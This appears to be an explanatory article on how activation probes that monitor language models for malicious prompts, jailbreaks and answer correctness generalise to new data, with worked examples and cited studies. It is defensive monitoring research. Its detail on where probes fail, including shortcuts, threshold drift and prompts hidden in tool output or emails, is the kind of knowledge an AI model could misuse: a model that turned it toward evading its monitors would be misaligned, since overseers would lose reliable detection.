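# How activation probes generalise to new data: training diversity and the choice of features

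## What is an activation probe, and what does it mean for one to generalise?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and predicts something about the text the model is processing, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether a statement is false. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on two image-recognition networks, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true.

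Probes are now used to monitor deployed models. Google runs probes on Gemini that draw on findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, having a second language model check every conversation could double the cost if it is about as capable as the model it checks. A probe adds very little to the cost, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. But users send text that isn't in the probe's training set, and a probe generalises to the extent that it still tells the two classes apart on such text.

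### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's current vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds that update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in probe experiments, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. Anyone building a probe therefore has to choose a layer and a token. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses the final layer and the last token of the user's message, because the activation there can carry information from the whole message.

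The simplest probe is linear. Write h for the activation, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a single number, the offset. Then

score = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each entry of h by the matching weight and adding up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and the score measures how far h lies along it. A positive score counts as a yes and a negative score as a no.

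Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. Most people add a penalty on large weights. With 4,096 weights and perhaps a thousand training examples, many directions will fit the training set perfectly, and the labels alone don't determine which one to use.

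A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting. Its direction is the average activation of the positive examples, μ₁, minus that of the negative examples, μ₀, so w = μ₁ − μ₀. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) classifies a sentence as grammatical when w·h is above zero. This rule puts the boundary through the origin; setting b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 puts it halfway between the two averages instead.

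*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls the difference-of-means method "mass-mean probing" and gives a reason to prefer it. Suppose truth lies along one direction, and statements also vary along another direction unrelated to truth. If the two directions are not at right angles, logistic regression will tilt w away from truth to cancel the irrelevant variation. The difference of means still points along truth, because the irrelevant variation averages out. In the paper's experiments, the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, including on out-of-distribution data, but the difference-of-means direction had more causal influence on the model's output.

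### Sparse autoencoders and the probes built on them

A single entry of a raw activation usually has no clear meaning of its own. It responds to several unrelated things at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a separate small network, and its training needs activations but no labels. Its encoder computes

z = σ(W h + b)

where W is a matrix with far more rows than h has entries, b is now a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. (It is not the squashing function of logistic regression, though papers use the same letter for both.) Each entry of z is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = D z + c, with D a second matrix and c another list of offsets. Each latent has its own column in D, a fixed direction, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of the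 directions of whichever latents are active. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping the number of active latents small. The autoencoder that Fomin uses for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 latents, of which about 47 are active on an average token.

Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept, and sometimes this seems to work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent whose automatically generated description was "mentions of living rooms".

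There are several ways to build a probe on an autoencoder's latents, and results for one may not hold for another. A one-latent probe applies a threshold to the single latent that best separates the classes. It works well only if the autoencoder, which was trained without the probe's labels, has learned one latent that separates the classes well.

A k-sparse probe can use only k latents. To build one, Kantamneni and colleagues average each latent over the positive training examples and over the negative ones, keep the k latents whose two averages differ most, and run logistic regression on those. They use 16 latents when they want a probe that a person can interpret and 128 when they want accuracy. Fomin runs logistic regression on all the latents, so the input is sparse but the probe is not k-sparse.

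One can also train a dense probe, meaning an ordinary linear probe, on the reconstruction ĥ instead of h, mostly as a diagnostic. If a dense probe succeeds on h but fails on ĥ, the autoencoder has lost the relevant information. If it succeeds on ĥ but the k-sparse probe fails, the information is still in the reconstruction, and either it is spread across more than k latents or the selection step picked the wrong ones.

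A probe applied to each token gives one score per token. Pooling combines the scores or activations of many tokens into one result for the whole text. Kramár and colleagues compare several pooling rules, including a plain mean, the highest token score, a weighting learned as part of the probe, and the highest average over any window of ten tokens.

### Ranking well and deciding well

The most common measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

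A working monitor needs a threshold because it has to either flag a message or let it pass. The relevant measure is then the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmful messages the monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of harmless ones (written TPR@FPR=1%, for true and false positive rate). The false-alarm rate has to be low because nearly all traffic is harmless. Even at 1%, a million harmless messages produce 10,000 false alarms. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

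In this invented example, AUROC stays perfect while accuracy at a fixed threshold falls. Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four harmless ones −1, −2, −3 and −4. With a threshold of 0, it makes no mistakes. Now suppose every score is 5 lower on prompts from a new source. The harmful prompts score between −4 and −1 and the harmless ones between −9 and −6. Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so AUROC is still 1.0, but at a threshold of 0 the probe flags nothing. If the scores had risen by 5 instead, it would have flagged everything. Moving the threshold to −5 would remove all the errors, but someone would need a few labelled examples from the new source to know which way to move it.

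Probe scores do drift between datasets in practice. Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts and found that the best threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.01 on some unseen datasets to 0.73 on another.

But resetting the threshold does not always help. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested a linear probe for malicious prompts on messages with about three ordinary typing slips added to each. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but detection at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, and no threshold could restore the original combination of the two rates. AUROC weights all pairs of harmful and harmless examples equally, so it changes little when a minority of harmful prompts fall to the level of the highest-scoring harmless ones, even though a monitor with a strict threshold misses those prompts.

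### What counts as new data

The traditional way to test a classifier is to shuffle the data, train on most of it, and test on the rest, which is called a random split. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits so that every example is used for testing. The probe hasn't been trained on the test examples, but they come from the same sources as the training examples, so this is in-distribution testing. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers on natural language processing, describes how for decades researchers required only that test examples be absent from the training data. Systems with excellent scores on random splits then failed on text that differed in genre, topic or how it was collected.

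Out-of-distribution data can differ from the training data in several ways, often more than one at once. The source may be new, as when a probe is tested on someone else's collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The topic may be new. Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds on harmless traffic unrelated to coding and test on coding requests. The format may change from a single question to a long exchange, or to an instruction hidden inside an email. Kantamneni and colleagues change the language of three of their test sets, and in others they alter names or replace historical figures with cartoon characters. Length can also change. In the Gemini study, the short attack prompts are under 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless test prompts average more than 900,000.

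In most of these cases, the probability p(x) of meeting a text x changes, but the probability p(y|x) that the text has label y stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, a request for a phishing email is harmful whether it is written in English or French.

Test data can also combine concepts in ways the probe never saw in training, even though it saw each concept there. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use three factors to study this. The training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pairs the first with the third. For example, a probe for harmful requests might train on harmful requests phrased as role-play and on harmless role-play in French, and then be tested on harmful requests in French. Barin-Pacela and colleagues can run this test on artificial data, where they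 control the factors, but they know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations in this way for natural text. There is therefore less evidence on this kind of shift than on the others.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing is a standard way to measure how well a probe generalises to a new source. It involves training the probe on all but one of a set of datasets, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this until each dataset has been left out once. Fomin did this with 17 datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts in total. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing.

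Scoring this procedure with AUROC requires both classes, but eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. One solution is to pool the predictions from all the held-out datasets and compute a single AUROC, but this penalises a probe whose scores are higher on one dataset than on another, even if it ranks examples well within each. In a similar test by David and colleagues with 29 datasets, one nonlinear probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 on the seven datasets that had both classes, but its AUROC was only 0.747 when they pooled those seven. They also report accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. They argue that tuning the threshold separately for each dataset would instead test whether a probe works when labelled data from the new setting is available.

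The difficulty of a held-out test depends on what stays in the training set. Fomin's collection has two datasets of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probe classified 71.1% of these requests correctly when one dataset was held out at a time, but only 44.6% when both were held out together. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies shared between datasets, all of them harmless, so a held-out harmless dataset may contain prompts that are also in the training set. These tests don't measure how well the probe works against an attacker who studies it and writes prompts to evade it.

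### Two remedies

One response to poor transfer is to change the training data. Training diversity is the number of different kinds of data in the training set, not the number of examples. If a set already has plenty of office emails, adding ten thousand more wouldn't make it more diverse, but adding a few hundred customer-support chats would.

The other response is feature choice, which means changing what the probe reads. Researchers can choose between raw activations and latents, and can vary the layer, the tokens and the pooling rule. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using latents to detect harmful intent in out-of-distribution prompts. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restrict the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. They conclude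 that the choice of directions largely determines how well a probe transfers. Kramár and colleagues, working on cyberattacks, conclude that better probe design is not enough without diverse training data.

The remedies also require different work. To diversify the training data, someone has to find or write new kinds of data, label them, and guess which kinds the monitor will be used on. Trying another layer or pooling rule needs no new labels, and neither does trying an autoencoder's latents if a suitable autoencoder already exists. But choosing among these options requires test data, and the option that scores best on a random split may not be best on text from a new source.

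## Why does a probe that is nearly perfect on its own data fail on new data?

A probe can separate its training examples using three kinds of pattern: noise, shortcuts and signal. Noise matches the labels in one sample by chance. A shortcut predicts the label throughout the source of the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if every harmful prompt comes from a list of blunt one-line requests and every harmless prompt comes from office email, the probe can use length to tell them apart. Signal predicts the label wherever people will use the probe. Most trained probes rely on some mixture of the three, and randomly splitting the data into training and test sets can only expose the noise, because the shortcuts work on both sets.

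Adding more training examples from the same source also removes only chance patterns, which differ from sample to sample and so average out as the sample grows. But in a collection ten times as large, with the same kinds of requests and emails, shortness would still predict harm just as well.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose an activation has two entries, and half of all prompts are harmful. The first entry is signal, averaging +1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. The second is a shortcut, averaging +2 and −2 respectively in the training data. Within each class, the two entries are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

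The best linear probe is w = (1, 2), with the threshold at zero. Harmful prompts have an average score of 1×1 + 2×2 = 5. The standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24, so the average harmful prompt is 2.24 standard deviations above the threshold. The probe gets 98.7% of prompts right.

In new data where the shortcut averages zero for both classes, the average score of a harmful prompt falls to 1. The standard deviation is still 2.24, because the second entry still varies and has the larger weight, so accuracy falls to 67.3%. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the probe also ranks prompts less accurately, with AUROC falling from 0.999 to 0.736.

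We can see how much more training data helps by adding 4,000 entries that have nothing to do with the label and training a difference-of-means probe. Each useless entry gets a small weight by chance. With n training examples, these weights raise the variance of the score from 5 to about 5 + 4,000/n. With 1,000 examples, accuracy is about 95.2% on data like the training data and 63.1% where the shortcut is uninformative. With 10,000 examples, it rises to 98.4% and 66.7%. More examples can't raise these accuracies above 98.7% and 67.3%.

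Adding data in which the shortcut is reversed helps much more. Suppose someone adds an equally large dataset in which the second entry averages −2 on harmful prompts. Across the two datasets combined, that entry averages zero in both classes. The best linear probe is now w = (1, 0), and its accuracy is 84.1% on each dataset and on data where the shortcut is uninformative. Accuracy on the original data falls from 98.7% to 84.1%, so anyone comparing the two probes on a random split of that data would wrongly choose the original one.

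The second dataset doesn't need to reverse the shortcut exactly. If the shortcut is uninformative there, fitting the combined data by least squares gives w = (1, ½), which correctly classifies 96.3% of the first dataset and 81.4% of the second.

Feature choice can work just as well. A probe that reads only the first entry reaches 84.1% on every dataset, even if all its training data comes from the first one. But this requires knowing which entry to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues select the latents with the largest difference between class averages, and that rule would keep the shortcut here. The resulting probe would be sparser than the original and transfer worse.

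| Probe | Weights | Shortcut at ±2 | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first dataset | (1, 2) | 98.7% | 67.3% | 9.0% |
| One feature, chosen on the first dataset | (0, 1) | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Trained on both datasets | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The one-feature probe would keep the signal instead of the shortcut if it were trained on both datasets. Sparsity limits how many features a probe uses, but it doesn't make the probe favour signal over shortcuts.

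A probe can use a shortcut even when the intended signal separates the classes perfectly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves this for max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If a shortcut also predicts the labels of those examples, giving it some weight increases that distance, so the probe uses it.

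### More examples of the same kind

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested how much adding examples changes a real probe, a difference-of-means direction meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is evaluating it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then used the same task texts with all of them. Pairing each evaluation version with each ordinary-use version gave 36 directions for each of ten models.

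Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Even with a single task, the similarity reached 0.9925. Directions built from different pairs of wordings had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Almost all the variation came from the wording, so more tasks could hardly have improved these directions. Noël also estimated how reliably such a probe can compare models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

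The number of examples matters more when the examples vary. In another researcher's data, where the tasks differed in surface form, a direction built from one task had a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from the full set. Directions built from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.931 with each other. A direction from one task was therefore very noisy, and using more examples removed the noise.

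### Shortcuts in probes for harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on ordinary instructions plus one set of harmful questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained with harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval was 99.5% accurate on a random split of the same data, but it detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. A probe trained with a different set of harmful questions detected 7.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

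Wang and colleagues tested what the probes relied on by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe trained on AdvBench classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests to remove their instruction-like phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0%. Besides this phrasing, the probes relied on alarming words, and they raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same problem, with false alarms on 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

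Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was between 84% and 100% accurate on the random splits, so surface cues are enough to separate the datasets, though a probe could still be using better features. The altered requests are stronger evidence that probes rely on surface cues, because the phrasing stayed the same while the harm disappeared. But all of these results use a fixed threshold, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a shift in scores.

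Fomin looked for shortcuts in a much broader collection. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, role-play jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails, code and software tool output. The harmless ones include Enron emails and several collections of general questions and instructions. Since most of the datasets contain only one class, anything that identifies one of those datasets also reveals the label.

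AUROC differed between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing on every model for which Fomin ran both tests. The gap was 0.084 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.080 on Gemma-3-27B, 0.154 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.165 on Qwen-3.5-2B. Success on one model was a poor guide to success on another. When Fomin excluded attacks hidden in tool outputs from training, the probe caught 98.9% of them on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B.

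Fomin first checked whether the activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. A linear classifier named the right dataset 96.6% of the time from sparse autoencoder latents and 89.1% of the time from raw activations, against about 6% for guessing. To find individual shortcuts, Fomin then retrained the latent-based probe with each dataset removed in turn and computed a retention score for each latent:

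retention = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

where i runs over all the datasets. If a latent has weight 2 in the full probe and 0.4 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin labels a latent a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. On Llama, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights were shortcuts by this rule, or 28%. On Gemma it was 44%. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

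Low retention doesn't prove that a latent is spurious. If one dataset has nearly all the examples of a real type of attack, a latent that detects the attack correctly will also lose weight when that dataset is missing. Setting the 14 latents to zero only lowered average AUROC on held-out datasets with both classes from 0.867 to 0.866. Other latents can make up for the missing ones, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

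Fomin also removed 16 directions from the raw activations, choosing those that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email attacks to a loss of 34.4 points on the attacks hidden in tool outputs. Accuracy should have risen if the removed directions had carried only shortcuts, so some of them apparently help to identify attacks too. This makes it hard to delete information about the dataset without also deleting information about attacks. Six other corrections, including reweighting the datasets and adversarial training, also failed to close the gap.

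Switching from raw activations to latents had mixed results. On Llama, AUROC under leave-one-dataset-out testing was 0.838 for latents and 0.912 for raw activations. Average accuracy, weighted by dataset size, was 74.5% for latents and 81.8% for raw activations. But about five points of that seven-point gap come from one large dataset, BIPIA, where latents scored 26.1% and raw activations 63.1%. Latents were ahead on nine of the 17 datasets, mostly by small margins. On Gemma, latents were ahead overall, with 76.2% accuracy against 68.3%.

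### Probes that predict whether an answer is correct

A probe can also fail when the activations still contain the information it was meant to find. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's own answer is right. Their most robust probe was a small neural network that takes as input the middle-layer activation averaged over the answer's tokens. Because this probe isn't linear, its results may not apply to linear probes.

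They measure performance with the prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, they discard answers, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and track the average quality of the rest. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random ordering scores 0. Every training set had 1,800 examples. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, these came from nine other datasets, some of which had the same task as the test data. In the different-task test, probes tested on question answering were trained only on summaries, and vice versa.

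| Model and type of answer | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short answers | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, short answers | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, long answers | 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

For short answers, the probability that Llama assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. The probe scored higher than that on the dataset it was trained on, but lower on every other dataset.

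More data of the same kinds made little difference. On a smaller group of test datasets, using four times as many examples raised the leave-one-dataset-out score from 0.36 to 0.40 and the different-task score from 0.30 to 0.32. These gains could be due to chance, since scores from repeated training runs had standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05 on the two tests. The choice of layer mattered far more. On Llama's short answers, a middle-layer probe scored somewhat higher than a final-layer probe on the dataset they were trained on (0.63 against 0.54) and much higher on a different task (0.35 against −0.14).

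Stacey and colleagues then tested whether information about correctness disappears from the activations on new data. For each training set, they fitted a simple linear model restricted to two directions. On PubMedQA, which has long answers to biomedical questions, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with answer quality when it was trained on PubMedQA data, but −0.07 and −0.09 when it was trained on data from elsewhere. The activations still contained the information, and Stacey and colleagues conclude that its relationship to the activations changes from one dataset to another.

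Part of what changes between datasets may be the labels, and a probe cannot transfer well if "correct" means different things in the training and test data. The scores above use an automatic measure of whether an answer agrees with a reference text. When GPT-5 graded the PubMedQA answers instead, for both training and testing, the probe's score rose from 0.39 to 0.69 on its own dataset, from 0.04 to 0.31 under leave-one-dataset-out testing, and from 0.19 to 0.46 on a different task.

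### How to tell the failures apart

A probe can fail on new data because the scale of its scores has shifted, because its direction is wrong, or because the model encodes the concept differently in that data. Each problem needs a different fix, so it helps to know which one has occurred.

A shifted scale, like the uniform drop in scores in the earlier invented example, is the easiest to recognise. On a labelled sample from the new source, AUROC is high but accuracy at the old threshold is low. Choosing a new threshold on part of the sample should restore accuracy on the rest.

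A large shift in the best threshold doesn't prove that a badly placed threshold is why a probe fails on new data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognise correct medical answers in textbook style, then reworded the test questions in three other styles. On Llama-3-8B, the best threshold was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual internet language. Using the best threshold for each new style raised accuracy by only three to six percentage points, even though those thresholds were chosen using the test labels. AUROC also fell from 0.81 to between 0.68 and 0.73, which changing the threshold can't fix.

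A single threshold can also fail because scores shift by topic within a dataset. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests five probes on 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless version of a request. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the original data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. Choosing a new threshold on other matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%. But within a pair, the harmful version scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. The probes could often tell two similar requests apart, but score differences between topics made the overall ranking less accurate. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) tests probes for whether a prompt contains enough information to answer a question. A new threshold removed much of the error on new scenarios, but again not all of it, and the rest depended on the negative examples used in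 training.

If AUROC on the new data is low, the next step is to train a fresh probe on some of that data and test it on the rest. If the fresh probe also scores poorly, the chosen layer and tokens may not contain the information in a form the probe can use, or the labels may be unreliable. Training on shuffled labels shows what scores chance can produce. When Mishra and colleagues did this, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but picking the best layer for each test raised the average to about 0.56 and the highest value to 0.62. A fresh probe that scores 0.6 after a search over layers may therefore be no better than chance.

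If a fresh probe trained on the new data succeeds, the activations contain the information and the old probe missed it. Mishra and colleagues found this when they moved from one set of medical exam questions, MedQA, to another, MedMCQA. The old probe's AUROC fell by 0.21 on average, to between 0.52 and 0.60. A fresh probe trained on MedMCQA reached 0.77, although the test covered only 20 questions, reworded in textbook style. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA didn't help the old probe. They suspect the drop comes from how the exam writers composed the wrong answers, but they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not test it directly.

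The old probe may have learned a shortcut, or the model may encode the concept differently in the new data. Researchers can test for a shortcut by editing the original data so that only the concept changes, as Wang and colleagues did with their harmless requests, and seeing whether the probe's score changes too. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to probes for whether a situation breaks a written rule. Deleting the rule or swapping it for another left accuracy unchanged, so the probes were responding to signs of wrongdoing in general. These probes had learned the wrong direction, which more varied training data or a better choice of features might correct.

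A different encoding is the better explanation when the old probe passes such tests on its own data, a probe trained on the new data works there, and neither probe works on the other's data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the cosine similarity between the probes' directions predicts transfer almost perfectly when it gives more weight to directions along which the test data varies, but it does not explain why the probes' directions differ.

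Training one probe on both datasets can also help show whether they share a signal, but its accuracy is easy to misread. In the worked example, separate probes reach 98.7% on their own datasets and the combined probe reaches 84.1%, even though the combined probe is the only one that found the shared signal. A combined probe can also do well on both datasets by adding two unrelated detectors. Testing it on a third dataset helps distinguish a shared signal, which should carry over to new data, from a sum of two dataset-specific detectors, which usually won't.

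## Do sparse autoencoder features transfer better than raw activations?

### Why a sparse probe might miss shortcuts

In the two-feature example of the last section, the shortcut was one strong feature, and a probe limited to a single feature used it. Real data probably often contains many weaker shortcuts instead. Harmful and harmless prompts from different sources may differ slightly in punctuation, length, vocabulary and a few hundred other ways, none of which would separate the classes by itself. A dense probe can combine all these small differences. A probe restricted to a handful of features can't, so if one feature matches the intended concept, the probe should use that one.

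Suppose an activation has one signal entry, which averages +2 on harmful prompts and −2 on harmless ones, and 400 weak cues, which each average +0.1 on harmful prompts and −0.1 on harmless ones. All the entries vary independently with variance 1. The best linear probe gives the signal a weight of 2 and each cue a weight of 0.1. Harmful prompts then have an average score of 2×2 + 400×0.1×0.1 = 8, with a standard deviation of about 2.83, and the probe classifies 99.8% of prompts correctly. In new data where the cues average zero, the average score falls to 4 and accuracy to 92.1%. If the cues reverse, the average score is 0 and accuracy is 50%. A probe that uses only the entry with the largest difference between classes would use the signal and be 97.7% accurate on all three kinds of data. That is about two percentage points worse than the first probe on the original data, but almost six points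 better when the cues average zero and almost 48 points better when they reverse.

The example requires the signal to sit in very few features and the shortcuts to be spread over many. Raw activations don't meet the first requirement, because each entry responds to several unrelated things, but latents might. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) say they tried latents for this reason in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and the autoencoder to have a latent or a small cluster of latents for each.

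A sparse autoencoder can't add information, because it computes its latents from the activation and loses some detail. Any advantage must come from how the probe is fitted. Many directions separate the training examples, and restricting the choice to a few meaningful latents might lead to one that generalises better. The restriction might also help when there are only 20 training examples or a third of the labels are wrong, because a probe with 16 inputs has less room to fit chance patterns than one with about 3,500.

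The second condition seems less likely to hold than the first. An autoencoder can give a shortcut its own latent, and some of the heavily weighted latents in Fomin's probes seemed to carry information about particular datasets. Smith and colleagues came to doubt their argument partly for this reason, but only after running the experiment.

### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

The experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The probes had to recognise prompts that ask for something harmful, including jailbreaks that got the model to comply. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. For out-of-distribution data, Smith and colleagues combined AdvBench with an internal set of chats and a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound toxic.

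They then made both classes harder. They wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak templates, four for training and two different ones for the out-of-distribution test. Where the templates varied in strength, they put the weaker ones in the training set. They also turned harmful texts into harmless prompts by adding an innocuous request, such as to count the words in the text (in training) or to put it in capital letters (in the test). This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

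Layer 20 gave the most reliable results. Pooling worked best when it took the highest value over all tokens, though reading only the marker that closes the user's turn was about as good. The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

The latents came from Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 2. After disappointing first results, the team suspected that the autoencoders lacked latents for concepts specific to chat, because the training text hadn't included the model's own replies. So they fine-tuned the autoencoders on conversations. Training new ones from scratch on chat data worked about as well.

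A probe on one original Gemma Scope latent did much worse than the dense probe and couldn't fit the training set. Fine-tuning the autoencoders closed about half of the gap, and their best single latent sometimes came close to the dense probe. Smith and colleagues then trained probes on 2 to 50 latents, which they chose either by the difference between class averages or by fitting a regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero and then refitting without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results. With five or more latents, the probes came close to the dense probe, and with around 20 they fitted the training set. They were also nearly perfect on new examples from the same sources, but still did worse than the dense probe on out-of-distribution data. The size of that gap is a little unclear, since Smith and colleagues describe performance as "distinctly worse" in their summary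 but the gap as small in their detailed results.

The sparse probes matched the dense probe on familiar data but transferred worse to new data. The prediction was that they would lose some accuracy on familiar data and transfer better.

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than a dense probe on the original activations, apparently in AUROC.

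| Autoencoder | Training data | New examples, same sources | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If the figures are AUROC, the dense probe on original activations misorders about one in a thousand pairs of out-of-distribution prompts, while the same kind of probe on the reconstruction misorders about one in twenty. The number of latents was not limited here, so sparsity in the probe can't be the cause. Smith and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder discards relevant information. That is likely, but the loss on familiar data is tiny, so the reconstruction still holds enough information to separate those prompts almost perfectly. The probe may instead have learned a different direction in the reconstructed activations that transfers worse. Training a new probe on reconstructions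 of the out-of-distribution prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

The study could show latents doing worse than the dense probe but not much better, because the dense probe already had an AUROC of 0.999. The argument for sparse features assumes that dense probes learn shortcuts that hurt them on new data, and here shortcuts had done the dense probe almost no harm.

The good score is surprising given how badly Wang and colleagues' probes did on AdvBench and HarmBench, but Wang and colleagues measured detection at a fixed threshold, not AUROC. Another difference is that Smith and colleagues' training set already contained jailbreaks, along with harmless prompts built around harmful text, so length or alarming words would have predicted the label poorly.

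Smith and colleagues had also used latents to clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Only the Alpaca prompts contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team also found formatting differences, such as brackets at the end of a prompt, and removed them before training the probes in the comparison. Without the autoencoder, the dense probe would presumably have learned some of these shortcuts and done worse. They acknowledge that this puts latents at a slight disadvantage in the comparison, though they think they could have found the same problems by other means.

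### Adding latents to a pool of methods

The DeepMind study tested one concept on one carefully built test set. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions. These range from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to ones that are hard even for a person, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used the base version of Gemma 2 9B, mostly at layer 20, with Gemma Scope autoencoders of three sizes, and probed only the last token.

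With that many datasets, some method will beat any other somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether someone who already had the usual methods would gain anything from having latents too. They call this test the "quiver of arrows". The quiver starts with five methods that read raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, they pick the method with the best AUROC on validation data and record its AUROC on test data. Then they add the latent-based probes, pick again, and record the change:

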